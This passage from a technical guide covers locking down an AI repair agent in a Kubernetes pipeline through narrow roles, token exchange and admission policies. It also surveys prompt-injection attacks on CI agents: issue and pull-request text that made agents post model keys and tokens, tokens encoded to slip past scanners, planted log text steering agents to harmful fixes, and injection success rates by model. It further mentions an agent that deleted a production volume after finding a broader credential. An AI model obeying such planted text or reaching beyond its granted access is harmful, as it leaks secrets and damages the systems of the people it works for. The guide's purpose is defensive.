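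A switch can also fail because of a programming mistake. According to GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), the tool server mcp-server-kubernetes hid forbidden tools from its list but still ran them if a client asked for them by name. In tests, a client deleted a pod in each of the three restricted modes. Version 3.6.0 fixed the mistake. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), calls the earlier control "effectively cosmetic". An agent could have triggered this bug without an attacker, for example by guessing a tool's name or remembering it from documentation. With a read-only role, the API server would have refused the deletion.

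Microsoft now describes AKS-MCP's three access levels more cautiously than it did at launch. Microsoft's *Announcing the AKS-MCP Server* (August 2025) presented them as an access control system that checks every command. The current documentation calls them a guardrail against accidents and "not a security boundary". It warns that anyone who can call the server's tools effectively has all the permissions of the account the server runs under. It also points out that a program in control of the server can normally run the same commands without it.

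According to its documentation, AKS-MCP supports only a single trusted user running the server on their own machine. Microsoft's *Connect your Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) cluster to AI agents* still recommends running it inside a cluster for production. The retailer needs to run its tool server outside the agent's job, so AKS-MCP is a poor choice unless the project supports remote use again.

Access rules enforced outside the MCP server are harder to bypass. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* lists a separate permission to call privileged tools on the Amazon-hosted EKS MCP server. AWS enforces it through its own access system, so changing a setting on the agent's machine doesn't remove it. But it covers only calls to that server, so an agent that can reach the cluster another way still needs a narrow role in the cluster.

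Several projects recommend restricting the account first. The Kubernetes MCP Server project advises production users to create a read-only service account, although the server works with an engineer's existing kubeconfig. An example from the MCP Lifecycle Operator, a Kubernetes project for running tool servers, gives the server the `view` role and turns on `read_only`.

For an agent that only investigates, the role should be the main protection and the switch a backup. The role the checkout agent uses for repairs has to allow `patch`, so in that case the tool server must be stricter than the role.

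The command `kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace shop` lists what an account may do in the `shop` namespace. The retailer should run it for both the agent's account and the tool server's account. The output lists the allowed verbs but not their effects. For the account in Helton's demonstration, the only notable line was `get` on `nodes/proxy`.

### Operations by effect and reversibility

| Operation | Permission | Real effect | Can someone undo it? |
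|---|---|---|---|
| Read pods, Deployments and ConfigMaps | `get`, `list` | Shows their state, and any passwords written into them | Not the disclosure, but exposed passwords are replaceable |
| Read container logs | `get` on `pods/log` | May reveal credentials or customer data | Not the disclosure |
| Read Secrets | `get`, `list` or `watch` | Reveals passwords, keys and tokens | Only by replacing each one |
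| Run a command in a container | `create` on `pods/exec`; before 1.35, `get` was enough | Anything the container can do | Depends on the command |
| Use the kubelet's API | `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Can run commands in any container on the node | Depends on the command, which the audit log won't show |
| Delete one of checkout's pods | `delete` on pods | Controller creates a replacement | Happens automatically |
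| Restart checkout | `patch` on Deployments | Replaces all pods in steps | Nothing to undo |
| Roll back checkout | `patch` on Deployments | Restores an earlier pod template | Yes, apart from changes to the database |
| Scale checkout to zero | `patch` on `deployments/scale` or Deployments | Takes the service down | Yes, with one command |
| Change checkout's image, command or volumes | `patch` on Deployments | Can run any program with access to the namespace's Secrets | The template yes, but not what the program did |
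| Create a pod | `create` on pods | Same access as above, through a new pod | The pod yes, but not what it did |
| Issue a token or impersonate a user | `create` on `serviceaccounts/token`, or `impersonate` | Gives the agent another identity's permissions | Access can end, but its use may have lasting effects |
| Grant a stronger role | `escalate` or `bind`, plus permission to edit roles or bindings | Can lead to control of the cluster | The role yes, but not what the agent did with it |
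| Delete the checkout Deployment | `delete` on Deployments | Removes the service and its rollout history | Yes, from the release files |
| Delete a CRD | `delete` on CRDs | Removes every object of that kind in the cluster | Only from Git or a backup |
| Delete the shop namespace | `delete` on namespaces | Removes every service, Secret and claim in shop | Partly, from release files and backups |
| Delete a volume claim | `delete` on claims | Destroys the data if the policy is Delete | With Retain, by hand; otherwise only from a backup or the provider |

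## Giving the agent its own identity and narrow permissions

The checkout agent needs to read pods, logs, events and Deployments in the `shop` namespace, and it may make two changes, a restart and a rollback. Roles can enforce most of these limits, but both changes need `patch`, which also allows far more dangerous edits. Admission policies have to block those edits.

### One identity for reading and two for writing

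The SREGym runs showed that agents spend most of a repair reading, so a read-only credential covers most of the agent's work. Two small tool servers in the cluster can make the changes using their own accounts, so the agent's job never needs a stronger credential.

| Identity | Holder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `github:checkout-diagnosis` | The agent's pipeline job | Read objects and logs in shop |
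| `checkout-restart` | Restart tool server | Restart checkout without changing what its pods run |
| `checkout-rollback` | Rollback tool server | Return checkout to its last good version |

The agent needs two accounts for write access, one for restarts and one for rollbacks. A restart must not change the image, but a rollback normally does, so a policy strict enough for restarts would block rollbacks if both used the same account.

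The tool servers and their service accounts belong in a separate namespace, here called `release-tools`. If the accounts were in `shop`, anyone who could create a pod there could run it under one of them. Podala Narasimha also advises against using a namespace's `default` service account. Pods whose templates don't name a service account all use `default`, so they would all get any permission granted to it.

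None of these identities comes from an engineer's kubeconfig.

When the retailer retires an agent, it should delete the agent's role bindings (the objects that assign roles to identities) along with the account. Kubernetes warns that anyone who can create a user with a deleted user's name inherits the rights still assigned to that name.

### Exchanging a pipeline token for cluster access

The agent's job runs on GitHub's machines, so it needs some way to prove to the cluster which job it is. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed identity tokens, lets it do this without a stored password:

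1. The job asks GitHub for a token and names an audience, the system that should accept it.
2. GitHub returns a signed token that expires within minutes. It contains claims, which are statements about the job, such as its repository and branch.
3. The job sends the token to the API server with each request.
4. The API server checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, then checks the expiry time, the audience and the claims. If everything matches, it treats the job as the user that its configuration specifies.

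The job's definition needs a few lines for this. An environment in GitHub is a named deployment target with its own rules and secrets.

```yaml
diagnose-checkout:
  environment: checkout-diagnosis
  permissions:
    contents: read
    actions: read
    id-token: write
```

The last permission only lets the job request identity tokens, despite the word "write". The other two let the agent read the code and the failed job's log.

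On the cluster's side, an administrator describes the acceptable tokens in the API server's authentication configuration:

```yaml
apiVersion: apiserver.config.k8s.io/v1
kind: AuthenticationConfiguration
jwt:
- issuer:
    url: <address of GitHub's token issuer>
    audiences: ["shop-cluster"]
  claimValidationRules:
  - claim: repository_id
    requiredValue: "481516"
  - claim: ref
    requiredValue: refs/heads/main
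  - claim: environment
    requiredValue: checkout-diagnosis
  claimMappings:
    username:
      expression: "'github:' + claims.environment"
```

GitHub signs tokens for every customer's jobs, so a valid signature alone proves very little. Each claim excludes a different group of jobs:

- **Repository.** This rule excludes other repositories, including other companies'. The numeric ID is safer than the name, which someone else may be able to register after the retailer renames or deletes the repository.
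- **Branch.** Without this rule, anyone who can push a branch could edit the job's definition there and run it with access to the cluster.
- **Environment.** The job that installs checkout runs from the same repository and branch. A different environment keeps the two jobs' access apart.

An administrator can also check which workflow file started the job and which event triggered it. This matters if other workflows in the repository could name the same environment.

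### Going through a cloud provider

Managed Kubernetes services often don't let customers edit the API server's configuration file. In that case, the job can exchange GitHub's token for temporary cloud credentials that the cluster accepts. The administrator puts the claim checks in the cloud role's trust policy, which determines who may use the role.

A mistake in the trust policy can give the wrong jobs access. Many trust policies check only the token's subject, a claim that combines several facts about the job. When a job names an environment, GitHub's default subject contains the environment but not the branch, so the retailer should also set the environment's rules to accept jobs only from `main`. A wildcard that accepts every repository in the retailer's organization would let unrelated projects use the role.

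The exchange also lengthens access because the temporary AWS credentials outlast GitHub's token. They last an hour by default and at least 15 minutes.

The cloud role can also give the agent permissions that its Kubernetes role doesn't include. On Google Kubernetes Engine, either Google's access system or RBAC can approve a request. A job with Google's "Kubernetes Engine Developer" role can change Deployments and read Secrets in all of the project's clusters, however narrow its Kubernetes role is. The agent's job needs only a cloud role that lets it look up the cluster.

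Some providers let an annotation on a service account select its cloud role. Podala Narasimha recommends that a platform team own the link between the account and the role, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't widen its cloud permissions.

### What a short-lived token does not prevent

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do while its job is running. PocketOS's agent deleted a production volume in nine seconds. The token's claims are also the same whether the agent is working correctly or is about to make a mistake.

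The job can also request new tokens, since a long diagnosis may need several. GitHub puts the URL and password for these requests in two environment variables that every step can read. An agent with a shell can use them to request a token for any audience, including another cluster or cloud account that trusts the same repository. The retailer can start the agent in a container without these variables and have a helper outside the container request tokens for only the intended audience. Every other system that trusts the repository should also require tokens from a different GitHub environment.

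The API server checks the token when a request begins, so an open request, such as a log stream, may continue after the token expires.

The tool servers need credentials too. When the agent requests a restart, the helper can get a GitHub token for the audience `checkout-tools`, and the tool server checks the same claims before acting. The tool server then contacts the API server with its service account's token. The kubelet replaces an automatically mounted token about every hour, but by default Kubernetes may accept each token for up to a year. An administrator can shorten this period by turning off automatic mounting and adding a token with an explicit lifetime of at least ten minutes to the pod. The API server also rejects such a token once its pod is gone.

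### A role that covers one namespace

The role for reading lists each kind of object that the diagnosis needs:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-diagnosis
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
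  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

The built-in `view` role would be quicker to assign, but it also lets the agent read ConfigMaps, where developers sometimes leave passwords. A wildcard would be worse because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, it grants access to every kind of object that exists now or is added later.

The restart account's role has a single rule, which names the Deployment:

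```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

The rollback account has the same rule and may also list ReplicaSets, where Kubernetes keeps earlier versions of the pod template. A role binding in the shop namespace connects each role to its identity. A cluster role binding would apply the same rules in every namespace, including any other namespace with a Deployment called checkout.

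Neither role includes `deployments/scale`. RBAC Atlas' *Update Deployment Scale (Resource Abuse/DoS)* rates permission to change it as a high risk, because an account with that permission can shut a service down or start enough copies to exhaust the cluster. Leaving it out isn't enough to prevent this, because an account that can patch the Deployment itself can also change the number of copies.

Restricting a role by object name works well for `checkout` because the name is fixed. It works less well elsewhere:

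- Pod names change with every release. The agent can therefore read the logs of every service in shop, not just checkout's. RBAC can't select pods by label, so the retailer would have to move checkout to its own namespace or serve its logs through a tool server that filters them.
- A rule with an object name allows `list` only if the request itself asks for that one name. An ordinary `kubectl get deployments` fails.
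- RBAC can't limit `create` to one name, because the API server may not know the new object's name when it checks the permission.
- The name doesn't restrict which parts of the object an account may patch.

The Kubernetes project is working on the last two limits. *KEP-5681* proposes conditional authorization, in which an authorization system could approve a request on the condition that the object meets certain criteria, such as having a particular name or label. In March, Láznička and Käldström (2026) reported in *SIG Auth* that the project had accepted the design but had not finished the code. Until conditional authorization is available, administrators have to grant overly broad permissions in RBAC and then restrict them with an admission policy.

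### An admission policy that allows only restarts

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is a rule that the API server evaluates itself, written in a small expression language called CEL. It can compare the object before a change (`oldObject`) with the object afterwards (`object`). The following policy applies to the restart account:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
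metadata:
  name: checkout-restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: restart-account
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:release-tools:checkout-restart'
  validations:
  - expression: >-
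      object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
    message: "a restart may not change what the pods run"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas &&
      object.spec.strategy == oldObject.spec.strategy &&
      object.spec.revisionHistoryLimit ==
        oldObject.spec.revisionHistoryLimit &&
      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused
    message: "a restart may not change the rollout settings"
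  - expression: >-
      object.metadata.?ownerReferences ==
      oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences
    message: "a restart may not change the owner"
```

The API server treats a patch as an `UPDATE`. A restart passes because it changes only the `restartedAt` annotation, which is in the template's metadata. The first validation compares everything else about the pods, including the image, command, volumes and service account.

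A policy that checked only the image and command would leave other ways to cause an outage or make one harder to repair. An account could change the rollout strategy so that Kubernetes stops all of checkout's pods before starting new ones. It could set the history limit to zero, which would remove the old versions needed for a rollback. It could also name a nonexistent object as checkout's owner. The garbage collector would then delete the Deployment, even though the account has no permission to delete anything.

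The policy still allows changes to the template's labels and other annotations. Some clusters run software that adds containers or Secrets to pods based on their annotations, and on those clusters the policy should compare those annotations too. Software that rewrites Deployments as they are saved can make the policy reject an ordinary restart.

A policy does nothing until a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding applies it, with `Deny` as its action. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* advises administrators to write and deploy these policies "with great caution", since they are part of the cluster's control plane.

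The rollback account needs a different rule, because the policy can't look up checkout's earlier versions. But the policy can compare the change with one object that the administrator chooses, called a parameter. After each healthy release, the installation job could save checkout's pod template in a built-in object called a PodTemplate. The rollback policy would then require `object.spec.template.spec == params.template.spec` and keep the other two validations. The rollback account could then restore only the last good version, provided it can't edit the saved template. An operator should try this on a test cluster first, because any difference between the saved template and the restored one would block the rollback.

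### Gaps in a published policy

An operator who doesn't want to write a policy could start with Podala Narasimha's sample, which applies to agents' service accounts and has three rules. Agents may not change workloads in their own namespace or in namespaces whose names start with `kube-`, may not delete workloads, and may not scale them to zero. None of these rules stops an agent from changing checkout's image or command. The third rule probably also fails to block the most common way of scaling a workload to zero.

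`kubectl scale` sends a small object called a Scale to `deployments/scale` rather than editing the Deployment directly, so a policy that covers only `deployments` doesn't check it. Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource* records this mistake in two of its own policies. The introductory example in the Kubernetes documentation, which limits a Deployment to five copies, has the same gap. In Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale*, a user reports that a limit of two copies didn't apply to `kubectl scale`. Kyverno's sample policy *Restrict Scale* covers both direct edits and `kubectl scale`.

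Podala Narasimha's policy avoids that mistake by listing `deployments/scale`. Its condition for the number of copies is the problem:

```
!has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

This policy accepts an object if the `replicas` field is missing or greater than zero. In NetApp's copy of the Kubernetes source code, the Scale object's `replicas` field is marked `omitempty`, so Kubernetes drops the field when its value is zero. A request for zero copies therefore reaches the policy without the field, and the policy accepts it. A Deployment keeps the zero, so the policy would still catch an agent that patches the Deployment directly.

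The condition should instead require the field to be present:

```
has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0
```

Kubernetes fills in a Deployment's number of copies before it evaluates policies, so this version shouldn't reject ordinary changes. The policy still needs its exception for deletions because they have no new object to examine. This analysis comes from reading the code, and an operator can confirm it with a dry run of `kubectl scale --replicas=0` under an agent's account that has permission to scale.

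In the paper's scenario of the malicious log line, the admission policy is supposed to reject the request to scale checkout to zero if the gateway fails to. Because of the gap, the policy would probably let the request through. The sample also ignores tool servers' accounts, although the paper says elsewhere that policies should cover them.

Deleting a whole namespace also gets past the policy. The policy covers only Deployments and StatefulSets (a similar kind of object for applications that store data), so it doesn't check a request to delete a Namespace. Once the API server accepts that request, the namespace controller deletes the contents under its own account, which the policy doesn't cover either. Adding `namespaces` to the policy's list of resources would block the original request, and volume claims need the same addition. It is simpler to leave permission to delete namespaces and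 volume claims out of the agent's role.

An autoscaler can cause a similar problem. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes has by default allowed autoscalers to reduce a service to zero pods if they use measurements from outside the pods, such as the length of a queue (Kubernetes, 2026). An agent with permission to edit autoscalers could set the minimum to zero and let the autoscaler's controller remove the pods. Again, the policy would not match the request, because it comes from the controller.

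The first rule has a gap too, because the paper's gateway runs in a namespace called `agentgateway-system`, which the `kube-` prefix doesn't cover. An agent with write access there could change the gateway that is supposed to restrict it.

An agent that can edit admission policies can remove them. By default, Kubernetes 1.37 also lets administrators load policies from files on the API server's disk, and these can block changes to the policies stored in the cluster. This feature is still in beta, and customers of managed services may not be able to use it.

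### Testing the permissions

`kubectl auth can-i` asks the API server whether an identity may make a request. An administrator can test another identity with `--as`:

```
kubectl auth can-i patch deployments/checkout --namespace shop \
  --as system:serviceaccount:release-tools:checkout-restart
```

The table lists the answers that the three roles should produce. Unless the query says otherwise, the namespace is shop.

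| Query after `can-i` | Diagnosis | Restart | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list pods` | yes | no | no |
| `get pods --subresource=log` | yes | no | no |
| `get deployments/checkout` | yes | yes | yes |
| `list replicasets` | yes | no | yes |
| `patch deployments/checkout` | no | yes | yes |
| `patch deployments` | no | no | no |
| `patch deployments/checkout --subresource=scale` | no | no | no |
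| `delete deployments/checkout` | no | no | no |
| `delete pods` | no | no | no |
| `create pods` | no | no | no |
| `list secrets` | no | no | no |
| `get pods --subresource=exec` | no | no | no |
| `create pods --subresource=exec` | no | no | no |
| `get nodes --subresource=proxy` | no | no | no |
| `create serviceaccounts --subresource=token` | no | no | no |
| `impersonate users` | no | no | no |
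| `delete namespaces/shop` | no | no | no |
| `list pods --namespace default` | no | no | no |

`can-i` needs the `--subresource` option to check whether an account can run commands in a pod. `can-i create pods/exec` instead checks whether the account can create a pod named "exec".

The pipeline can run these queries after every change to the cluster's roles and fail if an answer differs from the expected one. An unexpected "yes" usually means that another binding gives the identity more access, since RBAC has no deny rules. In *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control*, Käldström and Hausler suggest kubectl-who-can, which lists everyone who can make a given request, and audit2rbac, which derives a role from the requests in an audit log. A role derived from an agent's test run needs review because it will also permit any requests the agent made by mistake.

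The queries have blind spots. The Kubernetes documentation explains that admission control happens only after authorization, so `can-i` answers "yes" to patching checkout even if a policy would reject the particular patch. To test the policy, an administrator has to send an actual change as a dry run:

```
kubectl set image deployment/checkout checkout=registry/other:1 \
  --namespace shop --dry-run=server \
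  --as system:serviceaccount:release-tools:checkout-restart
```

The API server should refuse this with the message "a restart may not change what the pods run". The administrator should repeat the test with a changed command and a different number of replicas, then check that a real restart still works on a copy of checkout.

The queries also cover only one identity on one cluster, so they can't reveal a second credential in the job's files, such as the account-wide token that PocketOS's agent found. They don't show what a permission can lead to, either.

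### Acting with the requesting user's rights

Many agents take requests from people, for example through a chat window. If such an agent has broad permissions of its own, a junior developer can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. One remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of whoever made the request.

Podala Narasimha describes two ways to do this. In the first, a gateway exchanges the user's login token for a weaker one that names both the user and the agent, and each tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. In the second, the agent uses Kubernetes' impersonation feature. It authenticates as itself and adds a header with the user's name. The API server checks that the agent may impersonate that user, then applies the user's permissions to the request.

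Before constrained impersonation, an agent with the `impersonate` verb for an engineer could do everything the engineer could do, in every namespace. Constrained impersonation adds a second limit. Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) lists it as an early, optional feature in version 1.35 and a beta feature in 1.36, with a stable release planned for 1.38. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, it is on by default in 1.36.

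The agent now needs two permissions. To read Deployments for an engineer named Dana, it needs the first of these rules in a cluster role and the second in a role for shop:

```yaml
# cluster role: whom the agent may impersonate
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["dana"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]

# role in shop: what it may do while impersonating
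- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:get"]
```

Dana also needs permission to read Deployments, but the agent doesn't need that permission itself. The agent can therefore do something for Dana only if she is allowed to do it and the agent's own role allows it to do it for her.

Several details can weaken this protection:

- If the new checks fail, the API server falls back to the old `impersonate` verb. An agent that still has the old permission is as powerful as before, so administrators need to remove it.
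- Kubernetes pools the permitted actions across users. If an agent may read pods for Dana and create Secrets for Lee, it may do both for either of them, as far as their own rights allow.
- The header contains only a name. The API server can't tell whether Dana asked for anything, so the agent can act as her at any time. A token exchange is better in this respect because it starts from a token that the user supplied.
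- The `can-i impersonate users` query covers only the old verb. To find the new ones, an administrator has to look through the roles for verbs that begin with `impersonate:` or `impersonate-on:`.

Impersonation also conflicts with admission policies that identify an agent by its name. The API server replaces the agent's identity with the user's before it evaluates the request, and constrained impersonation deliberately does not pass the agent's identity to authorization systems. A policy that checks for accounts in the `agents` namespace would be given the username "dana" and allow the change. Podala Narasimha recommends both impersonation and such a policy, without mentioning that impersonation can make the policy ineffective. The audit log does record both names.

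Even when delegation works, it protects only against users with fewer rights than the agent. HelixML's founder was allowed to delete the company's CI system, so an agent limited to the founder's rights could have deleted it too. An agent working for an administrator still needs its own narrow permissions.

The checkout agent starts when a release fails, so it has no requesting user. The developer who merged the release didn't ask for a restart, so the agent should use its own identities.

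### Fixed roles and access for one task

A fixed role suits a program that makes the same requests every time, but an agent's requests depend on what it finds. To diagnose one failed release, the agent may only need to look at the pods, while another may lead it to a network rule, a full volume or a database in another namespace. To let the agent handle all of these, an administrator has to put every permission into one role, and the agent then holds all of them during even the simplest task. If the role is too narrow, the agent can't finish and may look for another way to get access, as PocketOS's agent did.

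Podala Narasimha proposes granting access for each task instead of for each agent product. For example, a separate program could create a role binding when a task starts and delete it when the task ends. RBAC bindings don't expire on their own, so a crash between those two steps would leave the access in place. On AWS, the program could instead request temporary credentials with an extra policy that narrows their permissions for one session.

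It is hard to decide which permissions a task needs before anyone knows the cause of the fault. If the agent chooses its own permissions, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong permissions, and the model becomes part of the access control. If an engineer approves each grant, an unattended pipeline has to wait. The program that grants access also needs considerable power, because it must be able to grant every permission a task might require. Podala Narasimha's paper does not measure whether granting access per task reduces harm.

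A workable compromise is to write a few roles in advance and assign one based on the event that starts the agent. After a failed checkout release, the agent would get the diagnosis role, and after a storage alert, it would get a role that can read volume claims. Neither the agent nor the text it reads would influence the choice. For checkout, the two tool servers already limit each change to a single call, so the agent never holds write access between calls. If the agent needs anything else for a diagnosis, it should include the API server's refusal in its report for an engineer to handle.

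## Protecting a pipeline agent from text written by outsiders

Even with narrow permissions, the checkout agent can do harm if an outsider steers it through prompt injection. It might copy customers' addresses out of the logs, or roll back a release that fixed a security flaw.

Two kinds of text can carry an injection to the agent:

- **Repository text** includes issues, pull requests, code comments and commit messages. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue or a pull request. A private one keeps strangers out, but their text can still arrive with open-source packages. A pull request that updates a package often quotes its release notes, and merging it can carry them into the commit message.
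- **Cluster text** includes logs, events and annotations. Customers write part of the logs whenever checkout records a failed request. An event can repeat the output of a failed health check, and annotations may come from third-party installation packages.

### From an issue to a leaked credential

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published an attack on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Each new issue started a GitHub Actions job in which an agent read and sorted the issue. The job held a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes testing the attack on a private copy of the repository, with test credentials, by opening an issue that contained extra instructions. The agent wrote the model key and the GitHub token into the issue, which anyone could have read if the repository had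 been public. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

The agent's tool list allowed only four commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Even an agent with so few tools can leak secrets if one of them publishes text.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported similar attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with assisting. Guan's post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, describes how each agent leaked credentials:

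- Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests, read instructions in a pull request's title and posted the keys in its review.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action read them in an issue's title and comments and posted its model key in a public comment.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent read them in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. Someone at the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would have seen only a harmless request.

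GitHub had further protected Copilot by removing credentials from the environment of shell commands, scanning commits for known token formats and blocking most network addresses. But the shell could still read the environment of other processes on the machine. Encoding the tokens hid them from the scanner, and Copilot could push them to GitHub because its normal work requires that connection.

Anthropic rated its flaw critical, blocked the one command Guan had used, and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that a different command gives the same result. GitHub closed the report, then reopened it and called the problem a known architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to reduce. Google paid a reward, but the post doesn't mention a fix.

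Microsoft found a related gap in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action and published the finding in June 2026. The action ran shell commands in a sandbox without credentials, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a lab test, the researchers disguised their request as a compliance review, and the agent read the model key from its own process and printed it in an altered form that GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognize. Six days after Microsoft's report, Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which blocked access to the files involved.

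Common login steps for Google Cloud, AWS, Azure and Docker also write credentials to ordinary files on disk, according to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*. Wiz found that models protect a pipeline's declared secrets carefully but may not treat these files as sensitive. In one test, Gemini refused to post a file's contents in an issue but printed them in the job log. A kubeconfig on the job's disk is the same kind of file, so it is exposed in the same way if the agent can read it.

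### Who can start the agent

By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for people with write access to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone run it. Daelman found that outsiders who can start Claude Code this way can almost always get it to leak a privileged GitHub token. Codex is vulnerable only if a second unsafe setting is also enabled.

Wiz found ways around the default check in repositories that admit bots. Both actions recognized a bot by its name, so if a repository admitted all bots, an attacker could create one and use it to start the agent. Many projects admit only Dependabot, GitHub's bot for package updates, but an attacker can ask Dependabot to act on the attacker's pull request, and GitHub then records Dependabot as having started the job. OpenAI has since added a more granular setting for bots and removed Dependabot from the accounts it trusts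 automatically. Anthropic clarified its documentation.

Most other actions leave the check to whoever writes the workflow, the file that defines a pipeline's jobs. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 public workflows that use AI. They judged 496 exploitable after reviewing each by hand, though they didn't attack them. Others had already reported 153 of these flaws, which remained unfixed.

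Their counts allow a comparison between actions:

| Action | Checks callers by default | Workflows scanned | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The default check probably explains much of the difference, but some of it may arise because people use these actions for different tasks. For example, projects often use `ai-inference` to summarize issues that strangers open.

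Checking who starts the job isn't enough for checkout. The agent starts when a release fails, so an attacker can plant text in the logs and wait for a colleague's failed release to start the agent.

The four security studies differ in how much depended on the owner's settings:

| Study | What it tested | What it exposed | What the vendor changed | What depended on settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
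| Daelman, December 2025 | Issue sorting in Google's Gemini CLI repository | Model key and GitHub token | Google fixed the workflow | Claude Code and Codex exclude outsiders unless a setting admits them |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action, Copilot Agent | Model keys and GitHub tokens | Anthropic blocked one command; GitHub called it a known limitation | Pull requests from outside copies get no secrets by default, but some triggers provide them |
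| Microsoft, June 2026 | Claude Code Action in a lab | Model key | Anthropic blocked the files | The test admitted users without write access |
| Wiz | Four popular AI actions | Cloud credentials in files; ways around caller checks | OpenAI added finer settings; Anthropic clarified its documentation | The bypasses needed a setting that admits bots |

### Misleading text in logs

Two experiments measured how often planted log text misleads agents that investigate faults. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) put harmful commands into 32 realistic AWS logs and error reports. Eight models, told to investigate and fix problems, read each one five times. The test program recorded their commands without running them. Shah also included ten harmless logs for comparison and repeated the test, telling the models not to carry out any fixes.

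| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
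| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text in the logs and in none with harmless logs. The planted text apparently still affected its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text, but it did so about as often with harmless logs, so the attack may have had little effect on that rate.

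The instruction not to make fixes worked well for every model except Llama. But Shah didn't write the planted text to overcome that instruction, and the instruction is of little use to an agent whose job includes repairs.

Microsoft's prompt injection filter caught one of the 32 attacks, and Google's caught none. Both filters detected the same commands when they appeared outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages seem to have hidden the attacks. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results.

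In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked from outside the application, much as a customer could. They sent faulty requests to three demonstration applications, which recorded parts of the requests in their logs and traces (records of a request's path through the services). The planted text contained a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a harmful remedy. The errors also triggered an alert that started the agent.

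The agents proposed the attackers' remedy in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Both models are much older than the best current ones. The researchers counted a proposal as a successful attack, so the results don't show how often an agent would have completed the change.

Ordinary injection phrases, which tell the model to ignore its instructions, failed every time in the same study, and the agents often identified them as an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer model, Gemini 4, which never closed a security alert because of such phrases in the logs. The paper calls this a weak test. An operator should therefore test an agent with false explanations that fit the application, because passing a test with stock phrases proves little.

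The most successful remedy, at 93%, was a downgrade to a version with a known security flaw. The checkout agent's rollback can also restore a security flaw if the failed release contained the fix. The retailer should mark such releases in the pipeline and configure the rollback server not to undo them without an engineer's approval.

### Masking what customers write

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes customers' text from logs before the agent reads them. It has two stages:

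1. Before the agent goes into use, a program sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application it can find. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to learn which fields outsiders can fill, and builds templates for those entries.
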